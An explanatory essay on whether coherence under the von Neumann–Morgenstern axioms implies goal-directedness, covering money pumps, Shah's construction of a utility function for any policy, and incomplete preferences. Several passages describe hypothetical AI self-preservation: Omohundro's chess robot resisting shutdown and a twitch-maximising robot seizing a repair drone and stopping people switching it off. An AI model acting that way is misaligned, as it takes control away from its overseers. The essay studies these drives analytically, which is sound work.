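# Goal-directedness as a property distinct from coherence

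## Preferences, utility functions and what coherence requires

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a robot. In the standard account, expected utility theory, an agent is *coherent* if its preferences meet the theory's conditions. Goal-directedness is a different property, which an agent has, roughly, when it works to bring something about, as a chess player works towards checkmate. Coherence does not imply goal-directedness. A robot whose motors run through meaningless movements, whatever their effects, can be perfectly coherent, though hardly anyone would say that it is pursuing a goal. This is possible because the conditions of coherence restrict so little. Some writing on advanced artificial intelligence has nonetheless treated coherence as a sign of goal-directedness,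 arguing that a capable enough machine would be coherent and would therefore have goals and pursue them.

### Preferences, lotteries, policies

A *preference* is a comparison between two options. Someone who would rather have an apple than a banana strictly prefers the apple, and someone who does not mind which they get is indifferent. "Weakly prefers" covers both cases. In symbols, L ≻ M means the agent strictly prefers L to M, L ~ M means it is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means it weakly prefers L to M.

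A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 2 for an apple and 1 for a banana. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so a coin toss between the apple and the banana has an expected utility of 1.5.

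Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a *history* as everything the agent has seen and done up to and including its latest observation, such as seeing rain, taking the umbrella, then seeing sun. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history. "Take the umbrella whenever the latest observation is rain" is a deterministic policy. A randomised policy gives each action a probability, such as a 90% chance of taking the umbrella when it rains.

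### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries fit an expected utility calculation exactly when they meet four conditions. Below, L, M and N are any lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M, or M ≽ L, or both.
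- *Transitivity.* Preferences do not run in circles: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity.* If M lies between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

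Each of these axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that a person would accept some sufficiently small risk of death for the chance of an extra ten dollars. Many people balk at that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

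L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω, and the sums run over all the outcomes. Each sum is an expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit: au + b serves as well as u, for any positive a.

A holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. By continuity, the traveller finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. By independence, the gamble can replace Bangkok as a prize in any lottery, so every lottery over the three cities is equivalent to one with some overall chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam.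 The traveller prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance of Cardiff. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is equivalent to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, so the traveller prefers a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam.

The theorem therefore gives a compact description of an agent's preferences. There are infinitely many lotteries over three cities, so describing an agent with arbitrary preferences might require an endless list of comparisons. If the agent satisfies the axioms, one number (the 3/4) determines every comparison, since the 0 and the 1 were free choices. The theorem doesn't specify what an agent should want. "Maximise your expected utility" is odd advice here, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and one that breaks them has no such function to maximise. An outcome can be anything, such as a fruit in the hand, the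 state of the world next Tuesday or an entire history.

### The money pump

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple. It pays a trader a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money, which is why this is called a *money pump*.

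Each trade was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, but the agent would rather have kept the apple and the three cents. Its preferences among fruits don't imply this, so the argument needs another premise. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses pizza toppings instead of fruit and notes in a footnote that he assumes the agent prefers more money to less (or more time, if the trades waste time). AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) instead adds a preference for any fruit over nothing. If money buys fruit, losing three cents then means losing fruit the agent wanted.

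Without such a premise, we can't say the agent has lost anything. AI Impacts notes that an agent might even reason that each exchange was good, that the exchanges together amount to paying three cents, and that paying three cents is therefore good. Similarly, a traveller who pays an airline to fly out and pays again to come home ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses this sort of case to argue that going round in a circle need not bother the agent who does it. Whether a sequence of trades is a money pump depends on what the agent cares about, and an observer who sees only the trades may be unable to tell.

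An agent that violates the independence axiom can also be made to lose money. Most people offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. These choices, a version of the Allais paradox, violate the axiom because each option in the second pair is a 50% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. Yudkowsky turns them into a money pump with a switch that selects one of the first two options, initially the certain million. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets the selected option. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player pays another penny to move it back. The player would have done better to leave the switch alone however the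 coin fell, again assuming that the player minds losing pennies.

The case is less clear for the other two axioms, continuity and completeness. Writers seldom use a money pump to defend continuity, and philosophers dispute whether an agent that violates completeness by having gaps in its preferences can be exploited by one.

### Three meanings of coherence

The word "coherent" gets attached to at least three properties, and much of the confusion about goals comes from sliding between them.

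An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). The axioms apply to preferences over every possible lottery, so they cover many choices the agent will never face.

An agent can also have a utility function in a behavioural sense, meaning that an observer can describe what it does as maximising one. An example from Yudkowsky shows how little this reveals about the agent's mind. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants to save as many lives as he can. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may think it indecent to put a price on a life and never have had any figure in mind.

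The remaining property is freedom from exploitation, which means that nobody can lead the agent through a series of choices that is sure to make it lose something it values and get nothing in return.

Even in ordinary cases, an agent with incoherent preferences can behave in a way that fits a utility function. Suppose the agent with circular preferences over fruit is only ever offered apples and bananas, and always takes the apple. Its preferences still violate transitivity, but its behaviour fits a utility function that ranks apples above bananas. It has never lost money to a trader, though it could lose money to one who also offered cherries. Even the circle of trades that loses it three cents fits some utility function, if the function can rank whole histories and ranks that one highest.

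Whether an agent's preferences are complete also depends on what we mean by preferences. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may have no view on some pairs of options. Some economists hold that preferences are just choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness is then automatic, because the agent has to pick something.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes two kinds of theorem. Some tie incoherent behaviour to *dominated strategies* (ones that do worse than some available alternative), while others map consistent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is of the second kind. It involves no traders or losses, so the money pump is a separate argument for accepting its axioms.

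From here on, *coherence*, unqualified, means that the agent's preferences, or the choices that express them, satisfy the axioms. The other two properties are referred to by their own descriptions.

### How goals came into it

In everyday speech, pursuing a goal means acting to bring about some result. A woman who wants to attend her brother's wedding books a train, and when the line closes she hires a car. People also say that dogs, companies and chess programs pursue goals, though there is little agreement on when this description stops being appropriate.

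Stephen Omohundro did much to link goal-directedness with coherence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to behave like the rational agents of economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains the reasoning. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and wear itself out. Market competitors exploit such flaws for profit, and natural selection works against them in animals, but both pressures act only on flaws that are currently being exploited. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove every flaw in advance, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Once its goals are in a utility function, it also has reason to protect them. Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot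 would resist being switched off because it could no longer play chess once it was off.

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal". He therefore assumes that the system has a goal, and argues from there that it will be coherent.

Yudkowsky's essay takes up a more general question: why would anybody expect a machine nobody has seen to have a utility function? His answer is that a machine much more capable than people would not visibly waste what it wants. If it did go in circles somewhere, people would not be able to catch it, so to them it would have to look coherent, and expected utility is the obvious model to reach for. He is careful to speak of how an observer can view the agent, and his agents also want things from the outset. Whether he meant to derive goals from coherence is something his readers still argue about. Many of them, at any rate,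 came away with an argument that has no goal among its premises:

1. A highly capable agent does not leave itself open to sure losses.
2. An agent that is not open to sure losses maximises expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility works to bring about the outcomes it values most.

If this argument is right, any highly capable agent has goals, whatever its makers intended. People still use its first two steps. Levine writes that an agent with intransitive preferences pays to make a cycle of trades and ends up poorer, so competition may eventually favour agents that are "well modeled as maximizing an objective", even if nobody designed them to be.

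The problem is that "maximises" changes meaning between step 2 and step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two readings of expected utility theory. On the first, an agent's utilities guide its preferences, while on the second, the theorist derives the utilities from preferences the agent already has. Step 3 is plausible on the first reading, since an agent that consults a ranking of outcomes and acts to get the best one is surely pursuing something. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports the second reading, where "maximises" means only that the agent's preferences are consistent.

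The same difficulty arises in a philosophical debate unrelated to machines. Expected utility theory seems to require both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends. There are many ways to be consistent, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends, although the theory's theorems make the two requirements look like one.

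## How any policy can be described as maximising utility

The argument from capability to goals is weakest at its last step, which goes from "maximises expected utility" to "works to bring about the outcomes it values most". *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, disputes that step. Shah was answering the worry that a machine much more capable than people would look to them like an expected utility maximiser, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. He accepted that the machine would look like one, but objected that the danger comes from pursuing goals, and that an agent can maximise expected utility, in the sense the theorems support, without pursuing any.

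### The argument

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, restated the argument as two premises and a conclusion. In the vocabulary of policies it runs:

1. Every policy maximises some utility function.
2. Not every policy is goal-directed.
3. So an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

Fernandez called this technically sound, though he thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

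Shah gave no formal definition of goal-directedness, so the second premise relies on the ordinary meaning of the term. AI Impacts describes it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. By that standard, the robot that makes meaningless movements is not goal-directed, and one such case is enough to support the premise. If the robot counted as having the goal of making exactly these movements, then everything would have a goal, and calling a machine goal-directed would be no reason to worry about it.

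The first premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. If the twitching robot maximises some utility function, that is enough to show that maximising utility doesn't imply having goals. If every policy maximises some utility function, then we also learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximises one, because this rules out no behaviour.

Shah distinguished two reasons for expecting advanced AI systems to have goals. One is that intelligence by itself implies them, and the other is that people are particularly likely to build systems that have them. His argument is only against the first.

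### The construction

To establish the first premise, Shah gave a recipe that turns any policy into a utility function. For a history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent scores a point at each step where it does what the policy prescribes. The utility of a history is its total number of points, so the utility function is history-based and rewards the agent's own actions directly.

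Suppose that the process never ends and that the policy is deterministic. Simply adding up the points won't do, because an agent that always complies scores infinitely many, and so does one that departs from the policy once and complies ever after. The usual remedy is to discount. Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and multiply the point for step t by γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An agent that always complies then earns

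1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No agent can earn more than one that always follows the policy, since the maximum score at each step is 1. An agent that departs from the policy at step t with nonzero probability loses γᵗ times that probability in expectation, so it earns strictly less. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that always follows the policy earns 10. An agent that departs at step 2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise follows the policy earns 10 − 0.5 × 0.81 = 9.595 in expectation.

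The proof assumes nothing about how the environment behaves. The policy still earns its point at every step if observations are random, adversarial or unrelated to the agent's actions. The proof assumes only that the policy prescribes an action after each history. The policy is also uniquely optimal, except that another policy earns the same total if it differs only after histories that never occur.

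Discounting makes the policy the only optimal one. If we instead score agents by their average points per step over the long run, the policy is still optimal, with an average of 1, but so is another policy that departs from it a thousand times and then follows it forever.

### When an action can end the process

The construction also works if every run lasts the same number of steps. It can fail when the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts.

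Consider a robot with two actions, *wave* and *off*, where *off* ends the run. Its policy is to switch off at the first step. A policy must specify an action for every possible history, including those that would arise only if the agent had departed from the policy. So this policy also specifies that if the robot has waved at the first step, it should wave twice more and then switch off.

Without discounting, a robot that follows the policy earns 1 point, because it switches off at once. A rival that waves first earns nothing for that step, but it then follows the policy for three steps (wave, wave, off) and earns 3. The rival therefore scores higher on the utility function we built from the policy.

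This matters because a robot that really maximised U would behave differently from the one we set out to describe. It would delay switching itself off to collect more points, much like Omohundro's chess robot, whereas under the original policy the robot switches itself off at once.

The remedy is in an earlier source that Shah cites for the construction, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training AI agents on a learned model of what their users want, and they needed to show that a suitable reward function exists to be learned. Their example, which they called trivial, rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably.

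To apply this to a single policy, let H contain only the histories that an agent following the policy could produce. A history that includes a departure from the policy is outside H, as are all its continuations, so the rewards stop permanently. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out the difference in a comment on Shah's post, saying that utility should be 0 at all future steps once the agent has departed from the policy, whatever it does afterwards.

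With that change, the robot that switches off at once still earns 1. The rival earns 0 for its first wave and for each of the next three steps, so its total is 0. In every case, a rival earns the same points as the policy until it first departs from it. At that step the policy earns a point and the rival doesn't, and the rival never earns another.

Once the agent departs from the policy, the repaired function assigns 0 to every course of action, so it no longer determines what the agent does next. If a fault makes the robot wave at the first step, the policy still prescribes two more waves and then *off*, but the repaired function gives that sequence the same value as any other.

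Two other scoring rules avoid this. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes that any policy becomes optimal if the reward for following it now is large enough to outweigh everything that could come later. If a run is certain to end, halving the reward at each step is enough, because all the later steps together are then worth less than the present one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a score of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to any other action. No step can earn a positive score, so an agent gains nothing by prolonging the run. The paper proves the result for policies that depend only on the current state of the environment, but the same scoring works for policies that depend on the whole history.

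| Scoring rule | Switches off at once | Waves, then complies for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for complying, 0 for departing | 1 | 3 |
| As above, but 0 for ever after the first departure | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for complying, with each step worth half the one before | 1 | 7/8 |
| 0 for complying, −1 for departing | 0 | −1 |

The better robot in the top row is not the better one in the bottom row, because the two rules differ by 1 at each step and the runs have different lengths. Subtracting 1 at each step takes 1 from a run of one step and 4 from a run of four, which changes how the two runs compare. Moving the zero point of a utility function leaves comparisons unchanged only if it shifts the utility of every whole outcome, here a whole history, by the same amount. Subtracting 1 at each step does this when all runs are equally long, so both rules then give the same ranking.

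The first premise therefore holds despite the objection, whether or not the process ends, although the formula in Shah's post needs amending for some processes that end.

### Why not a constant utility function?

Giving every history the same utility, say 0, is a much simpler way to make the first premise true. No policy can then do better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the twitching robot's. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial if all policies have the same value under it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* likewise notes that if an agent's utility depends only on the final state of the world, and all final states are equally good, it doesn't matter what the agent does.

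The argument would be easy to dismiss if a constant utility function were the only way to defend its premise. An agent that maximises a constant function does as well as possible only because no outcome is better or worse than any other. A critic could reasonably object that maximising should mean maximising something that varies.

Requiring the utility function to vary is not enough. Suppose a function gives −1 to one history, in which the agent waves a million times in a row, and 0 to every other history. Any policy that is sure to avoid that one history is optimal. A better test is whether the policy is uniquely optimal. Under a constant function, an agent that always takes the apple and one that always takes the banana are both optimal, so knowing the function doesn't help predict which fruit an agent will take. If a policy is uniquely optimal, someone who knows only the utility function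 and the environment can work out what the agent will do.

Shah's construction passes this test for deterministic policies, so requiring the utility function to distinguish between policies, or even to pick out exactly one, doesn't rule out the twitching robot. Randomised policies don't pass in the same way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no reward based only on the current state and action makes an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy.

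We learn nothing about the agent from such a function that we didn't already know from its policy. To find the agent's next action, we look up which action scores 1, but we had to consult the policy to assign that score. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations and then takes one of two actions, ten times over. It can face 699,050 different histories, so an arbitrary policy is a table with 699,050 rows, and U is a table with two scores for each row. For the traveller choosing between three cities, one number was enough. Some policies are short, such as "always wave", and U is then short too, but only because the policy is.

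### The Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function

Shah said that the construction was not new and that he thought he had also seen it elsewhere. It had already come up on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in an argument about whether humans have utility functions. One participant thought the evidence was overwhelming that they don't. Another replied that a utility function can reproduce any behaviour. Someone answered that, in that case, everyone's utility function simply assigns 1 to the histories in which they do what they actually do, and 0 to the rest. A commenter called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function" and considered it useless.

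The name refers to a fallacy, which *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* (2010) illustrates with the story of a man who fires at the side of a barn several times and then draws a target around most of the bullet holes. The holes inside the target are no evidence that he can shoot. Similarly, the agent's perfect score on U is no evidence that it was aiming at anything, because we constructed U from the agent's behaviour.

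The commenter complained that nobody can calculate such a function except in hindsight, so the agent can't use it to choose and an observer can't use it to predict. This is right about an observer who has only seen the agent act. Any record of behaviour fits many policies that differ in what the agent will do in future, and each policy has its own sharpshooter function. Shah, however, supposes that we know the entire policy, including what the agent would do after histories that haven't happened. The function then gives only the predictions we already had. In both cases, fitting the function to the agent teaches us nothing about it, and Shah's argument relies on this.

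### What the theorem still excludes

Shah raised the worry that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved nothing if every policy maximises some utility function. He answered that the construction starts from a policy that leads to a history with certainty, while most of their axioms are about lotteries.

In a deterministic world where the agent knows which history each course of action leads to, it never has to choose between mixtures of outcomes. Continuity and independence are conditions on such mixtures, so they don't constrain its choices. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, and transitivity is the only condition left to satisfy.

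Transitivity can be a severe condition. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to choose one outcome from each pair, but only 3,628,800 of these patterns are transitive. To show that an agent's preferences form a cycle, however, we have to offer it the same outcomes more than once. We can't do this when the outcomes are whole histories, because after the agent's first choice, every history still open to it includes that choice.

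The agent's choices never form a cycle. To show this, we can rank histories by how many times the agent departs from its policy, with fewer departures ranked higher. Whatever has happened so far, following the policy from then on adds no departures, so it leads to the highest-ranked history still available. Every choice the agent makes therefore agrees with this ranking, which can't contain a cycle because it orders histories by a number.

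The theorem has more content when the choices are between lotteries and the same prizes appear in different lotteries. Consider again the Allais choices, in which someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let getting nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility a, and $5 million have utility b. The first choice requires a > 0.9b. The second requires 0.45b > 0.5a, or equivalently 0.9b > a. No values of a and b satisfy both, so no utility function on sums of money fits these choices.

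The contradiction disappears if the outcomes are histories. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is a different history from ending up with nothing after an ordinary gamble, so it can have a lower utility. Give it −2, and let a = 1 and b = 1.2. The certain million is then worth 1, against 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.88 for the gamble, while in the second pair the 45% chance is worth 0.54 against 0.5. Both choices now maximise expected utility. (The philosophers James Dreier and John Broome have discussed whether describing options this finely leaves the axioms with any force.)

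Formally, the sharpshooter function is a utility function in the theorem's sense, though the commenter who named it also objected that it isn't, because it scores what happens and doesn't rank lotteries. If someone actually runs a lottery, the draw becomes part of the agent's history, and the agent's response to it scores 1 or 0 like anything else. But since every history has a score, we can rank all lotteries over histories by their expected scores, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms.

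The objection does identify a real gap, though, because nothing about the agent supports those averages. Suppose we score the twitching robot by its number of departures, as above, subtracting 1 for each. A history with exactly one departure is then as good as a coin toss between no departures and two. If we instead subtract the square of the number of departures, the certain single departure scores −1 and the coin toss averages −2, so the single departure is better. Both functions make the robot's policy uniquely optimal, and we couldn't tell from its movements which is correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could prove that their utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit because they assumed that the agent has preferences between all lotteries, and a policy alone doesn't supply those preferences.

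The main dispute over the first premise is about what utility may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* holds that the familiar criticism, that anything maximises something, usually comes from misunderstanding coherence. It says coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at a final time, so a function that directly rewards whatever the system does along the way doesn't count. It exempts Shah, who, it says, knew the observation was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point. The two positions are compatible. Shah's construction shows that the axioms don't limit what utility may depend on, so anyone arguing from coherence to goals has to add and justify such a limit.

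## Cases that separate coherence from pursuing a goal

Shah's argument requires at least one coherent policy that nobody would call goal-directed. He offered several, but readers have objected to most of them, usually arguing that the agent does have a goal. There are also agents that clearly pursue a goal but are not coherent, so either property can occur without the other.

### Coherent agents without a goal

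Suppose a robot's memory holds a list of ten thousand movements, such as raising the left arm or turning the wrist. A clock steps through the list and the motors carry out each entry. If someone puts a vase within reach, the arm may knock it over or miss it, depending on which entry the motors are carrying out.

A history-based utility function that subtracts 1 for every departure from the list makes this twitching robot's policy uniquely optimal, so the robot is coherent in the behavioural sense. It is harder to say that the robot has preferences, and Shah remarked that it therefore means rather little to talk of exploiting it. If a swindler puts a "pay" button where the arm will land, the robot will press it until its owner's account is empty. The robot still loses no utility, because the function ranks histories only by the robot's movements.

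When we explain an action by a goal, we imply something about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The woman travelling to her brother's wedding takes the train if it is running and hires a car if it isn't, and the wedding explains both. No result explains the robot's movements in this way, because the robot would make the next movement on its list even if we moved the vase or flooded the room.

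Shah argued that such a robot could be intelligent, in response to the objection that it may be too stupid to be relevant to an argument about capable machines. It might contain a part that predicts very accurately how the world will go, and how to change it, as long as those predictions never reach the motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is an empirical fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from coherence.

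Another of Shah's agents always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Some situations offer no such action and others offer several, so the fixed-rule agent considered here picks whichever available action comes first alphabetically. Unlike the twitching robot, it has to observe its situation, at least enough to know which actions are available.

When offered fruit, the agent takes apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and apples over cherries. Utilities of 3 for apples, 2 for bananas and 1 for cherries fit these choices, and they can be assigned to ordinary outcomes (a fruit in the hand) instead of histories. A trader can't lead the agent through a series of swaps, each of which it prefers, back to the fruit it started with. Someone who saw only these choices would suppose that the agent likes apples.

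If the menu is printed in French, the fruits are *banane*, *cerise* and *pomme*, and the agent takes the banana first and the apple last, although the fruit hasn't changed. A trader can keep taking the agent's money by switching between the two menus, because "apple, less a cent" comes before "banana" in English and "banane, moins un centime" comes before "pomme" in French. Even if the menu stays in English, the utilities above fail to predict the agent's choices between gambles and sure things. The agent takes a cherry, worth 1, over a "coin toss between apple and banana", worth 2.5, because "cherry" comes first alphabetically. To fit everything the agent does, we have to return to a history-based function that gives a point for each choice made by the rule. This agent is therefore also coherent in the behavioural sense, but a function on fruit describes it only while the menu offers sure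 things under fixed names.

The fixed-rule agent's choices depend on spelling, so no result it might be trying to bring about explains them. An agent that *wanted* to perform A-actions would pass one up today if that let it perform ten tomorrow, but the fixed-rule agent never passes one up.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the post before the one on coherence, Shah suggested that an agent is intuitively goal-directed if it searches through its actions and picks the best by some measure of goodness, but he had to make an exception for the letter-A agent. A commenter replied that the exception depends only on labels, and that a definition could forbid the measure to depend on how the agent represents its options. This handles the French menu, but other arbitrary rules would still be allowed. "Take whatever is on the left" depends on where things are rather than what they are called,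 and an agent that follows it needn't make any effort to get one fruit rather than another.

Unlike the previous two agents, whose preferences we supply from outside, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can have preferences of its own. Suppose that it has considered every pair of lotteries and holds L ~ M each time. Its preferences are complete because it can compare any two lotteries, and transitive because all lotteries are tied. Continuity holds because any gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M, and independence holds because mixing a third lottery into both sides of a tie leaves a tie. A constant utility function represents these preferences, so the agent is coherent in the full von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. It is also free from exploitation, but only because it values nothing that anyone could take, and it might well give its savings to anyone who asked.

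This agent is indifferent between all outcomes, so it never has a reason to act for the sake of a result. One reviewer of Shah's post counted the claim that nobody could get you to hand over unlimited money for nothing as a coherence argument, and thought it implied some goal-directedness. It does, but the goal comes from the assumption that you mind losing the money. The four axioms don't include that assumption, and the indifferent agent satisfies them.

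### Twitching and wanting to twitch

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez distinguished a robot that just twitches from one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. This difference had already been argued over under Shah's post, where a commenter objected that a constantly twitching agent could still be a threat if it were trying to make sure it kept twitching, because it might try to gain control of resources to guard against breaking down.

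Shah agreed that a very capable agent trying to maximise its twitching would be dangerous, but he hadn't defined his robot by a utility function. Something drives the motors (Shah adopted a reader's suggestion of a random number generator), and we add the utility function afterwards as a description. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, we conclude that the function must have favoured a history in which the robot broke down at exactly that moment.

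Another commenter offered a utility function under which even a robot that does value twitching would never be distracted from it. A twitch at step t is worth (1/3)ᵗ. To see how this works, suppose that a wire is about to fail, and that unless the robot spends the present step mending it, this twitch will be its last. If the robot discounts each step by a factor γ, twitching now earns 1 and then nothing. Mending the wire earns nothing now and afterwards

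γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Mending is worth 9 when γ = 0.9, so the robot mends the wire. With γ = 1/3, it is worth only 1/2, so the robot twitches and lets the wire fail. For any γ below 1/2, all the twitches it could make later are together worth less than the one it can make now.

The objector replied that if something had already stopped the robot from twitching, even this impatient version would do whatever let it twitch again soonest, which might mean taking over a repair drone. The other commenter answered that in the standard formal model an agent can always take any of its actions, so the situation can't arise. The objector responded that the model is an abstraction and that the connection to a real motor can break. The discussion ended with a challenge to describe the process inside the robot that both sends the signal to twitch and infers that the signal might not get through.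 The other commenter claimed that for any reasonable process of that kind, some goal would make the robot twitch at every step regardless.

I'd put the disagreement down to what the utility function counts.

If the utility function counts signals sent to the motors, cutting a wire doesn't reduce the robot's utility, because the robot can still send signals down it. If the function counts arm movements, a cut wire stops the robot from gaining any utility, so a robot that plans by that function will look for a soldering iron to repair the wire. It will also secure its power supply and try to stop people from switching it off, although none of these actions is a twitch. The twitching robot does none of this, so it behaves like the impatient planner only while its wires are intact.

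A planner that values only the signals is a harder case, because it sends the same signals as the twitching robot in every circumstance. Whether it has a goal that the twitching robot lacks depends on whether goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour or of its internal workings.

### Goal-directed agents that are not coherent

We can find agents that pursue goals incoherently only if we treat ordinary things as the outcomes, such as holding a piece of fruit or winning a game. If we treat whole histories as the outcomes, no behaviour is incoherent.

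A shopper might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and still save for her fruit, get up early for the market, and cycle to the next town when the market is shut. A trader could use her as a money pump, charging a small fee for each swap, until she had paid the price of an apple. No utility function on the three fruits fits her preferences, but assuming that she is after fruit is still a good way to predict where she will be on Saturday morning.

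A defender of coherence could say that her goal lies in the consistent part of her preferences, since she always prefers some fruit to none. That seems right, and every goal may even need some consistent preference of this kind. But the axioms apply to all of an agent's preferences together, and hers violate them.

A weak chess player can have perfectly consistent preferences about the result (a win over a draw, a draw over a loss) and still choose incoherently among moves. Suppose he compares moves two at a time. He prefers attacking to defending because the attack looks strong, defending to grabbing a pawn because the grab looks risky, and grabbing the pawn to attacking because it wins material. His move then depends on the order in which he thinks of the options. If he thinks of the attack first, then the defence, then the pawn, he takes the pawn. If he starts with the defence, then considers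 the pawn and then the attack, he attacks. He is still trying to win, and if his opponent leaves a queen undefended, he will probably take it.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent can also fail to be coherent by having no view on some pairs of options. Suppose a woman is searching for two lost heirlooms, a Fabergé egg and her parents' wedding album. She writes to auction houses and follows up every lead. If she could have only one, she wouldn't prefer either to the other.

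This might be mere indifference, which completeness allows. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose egg and album these are, gives a test. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter. If she still has no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. (The test needs something that the agent strictly prefers. It can't distinguish the agent that is indifferent between all outcomes from an agent that has no preferences whatsoever.)

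In 2023 Thornley argued that people who write about advanced AI had been citing theorems that don't exist. These writers often state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated, in Thornley's sense, if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies, and neither are the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

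That leaves the money pump. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The woman prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. A dealer offers her B for it, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers A− for B, and she may accept that too. She now has A− when she could have kept A.

Her preferences don't force her to make both trades, however. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Because she has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. She prefers neither A nor A− to B, so refusing A− goes against none of her preferences, and she hasn't ended up with something worse than she started with.

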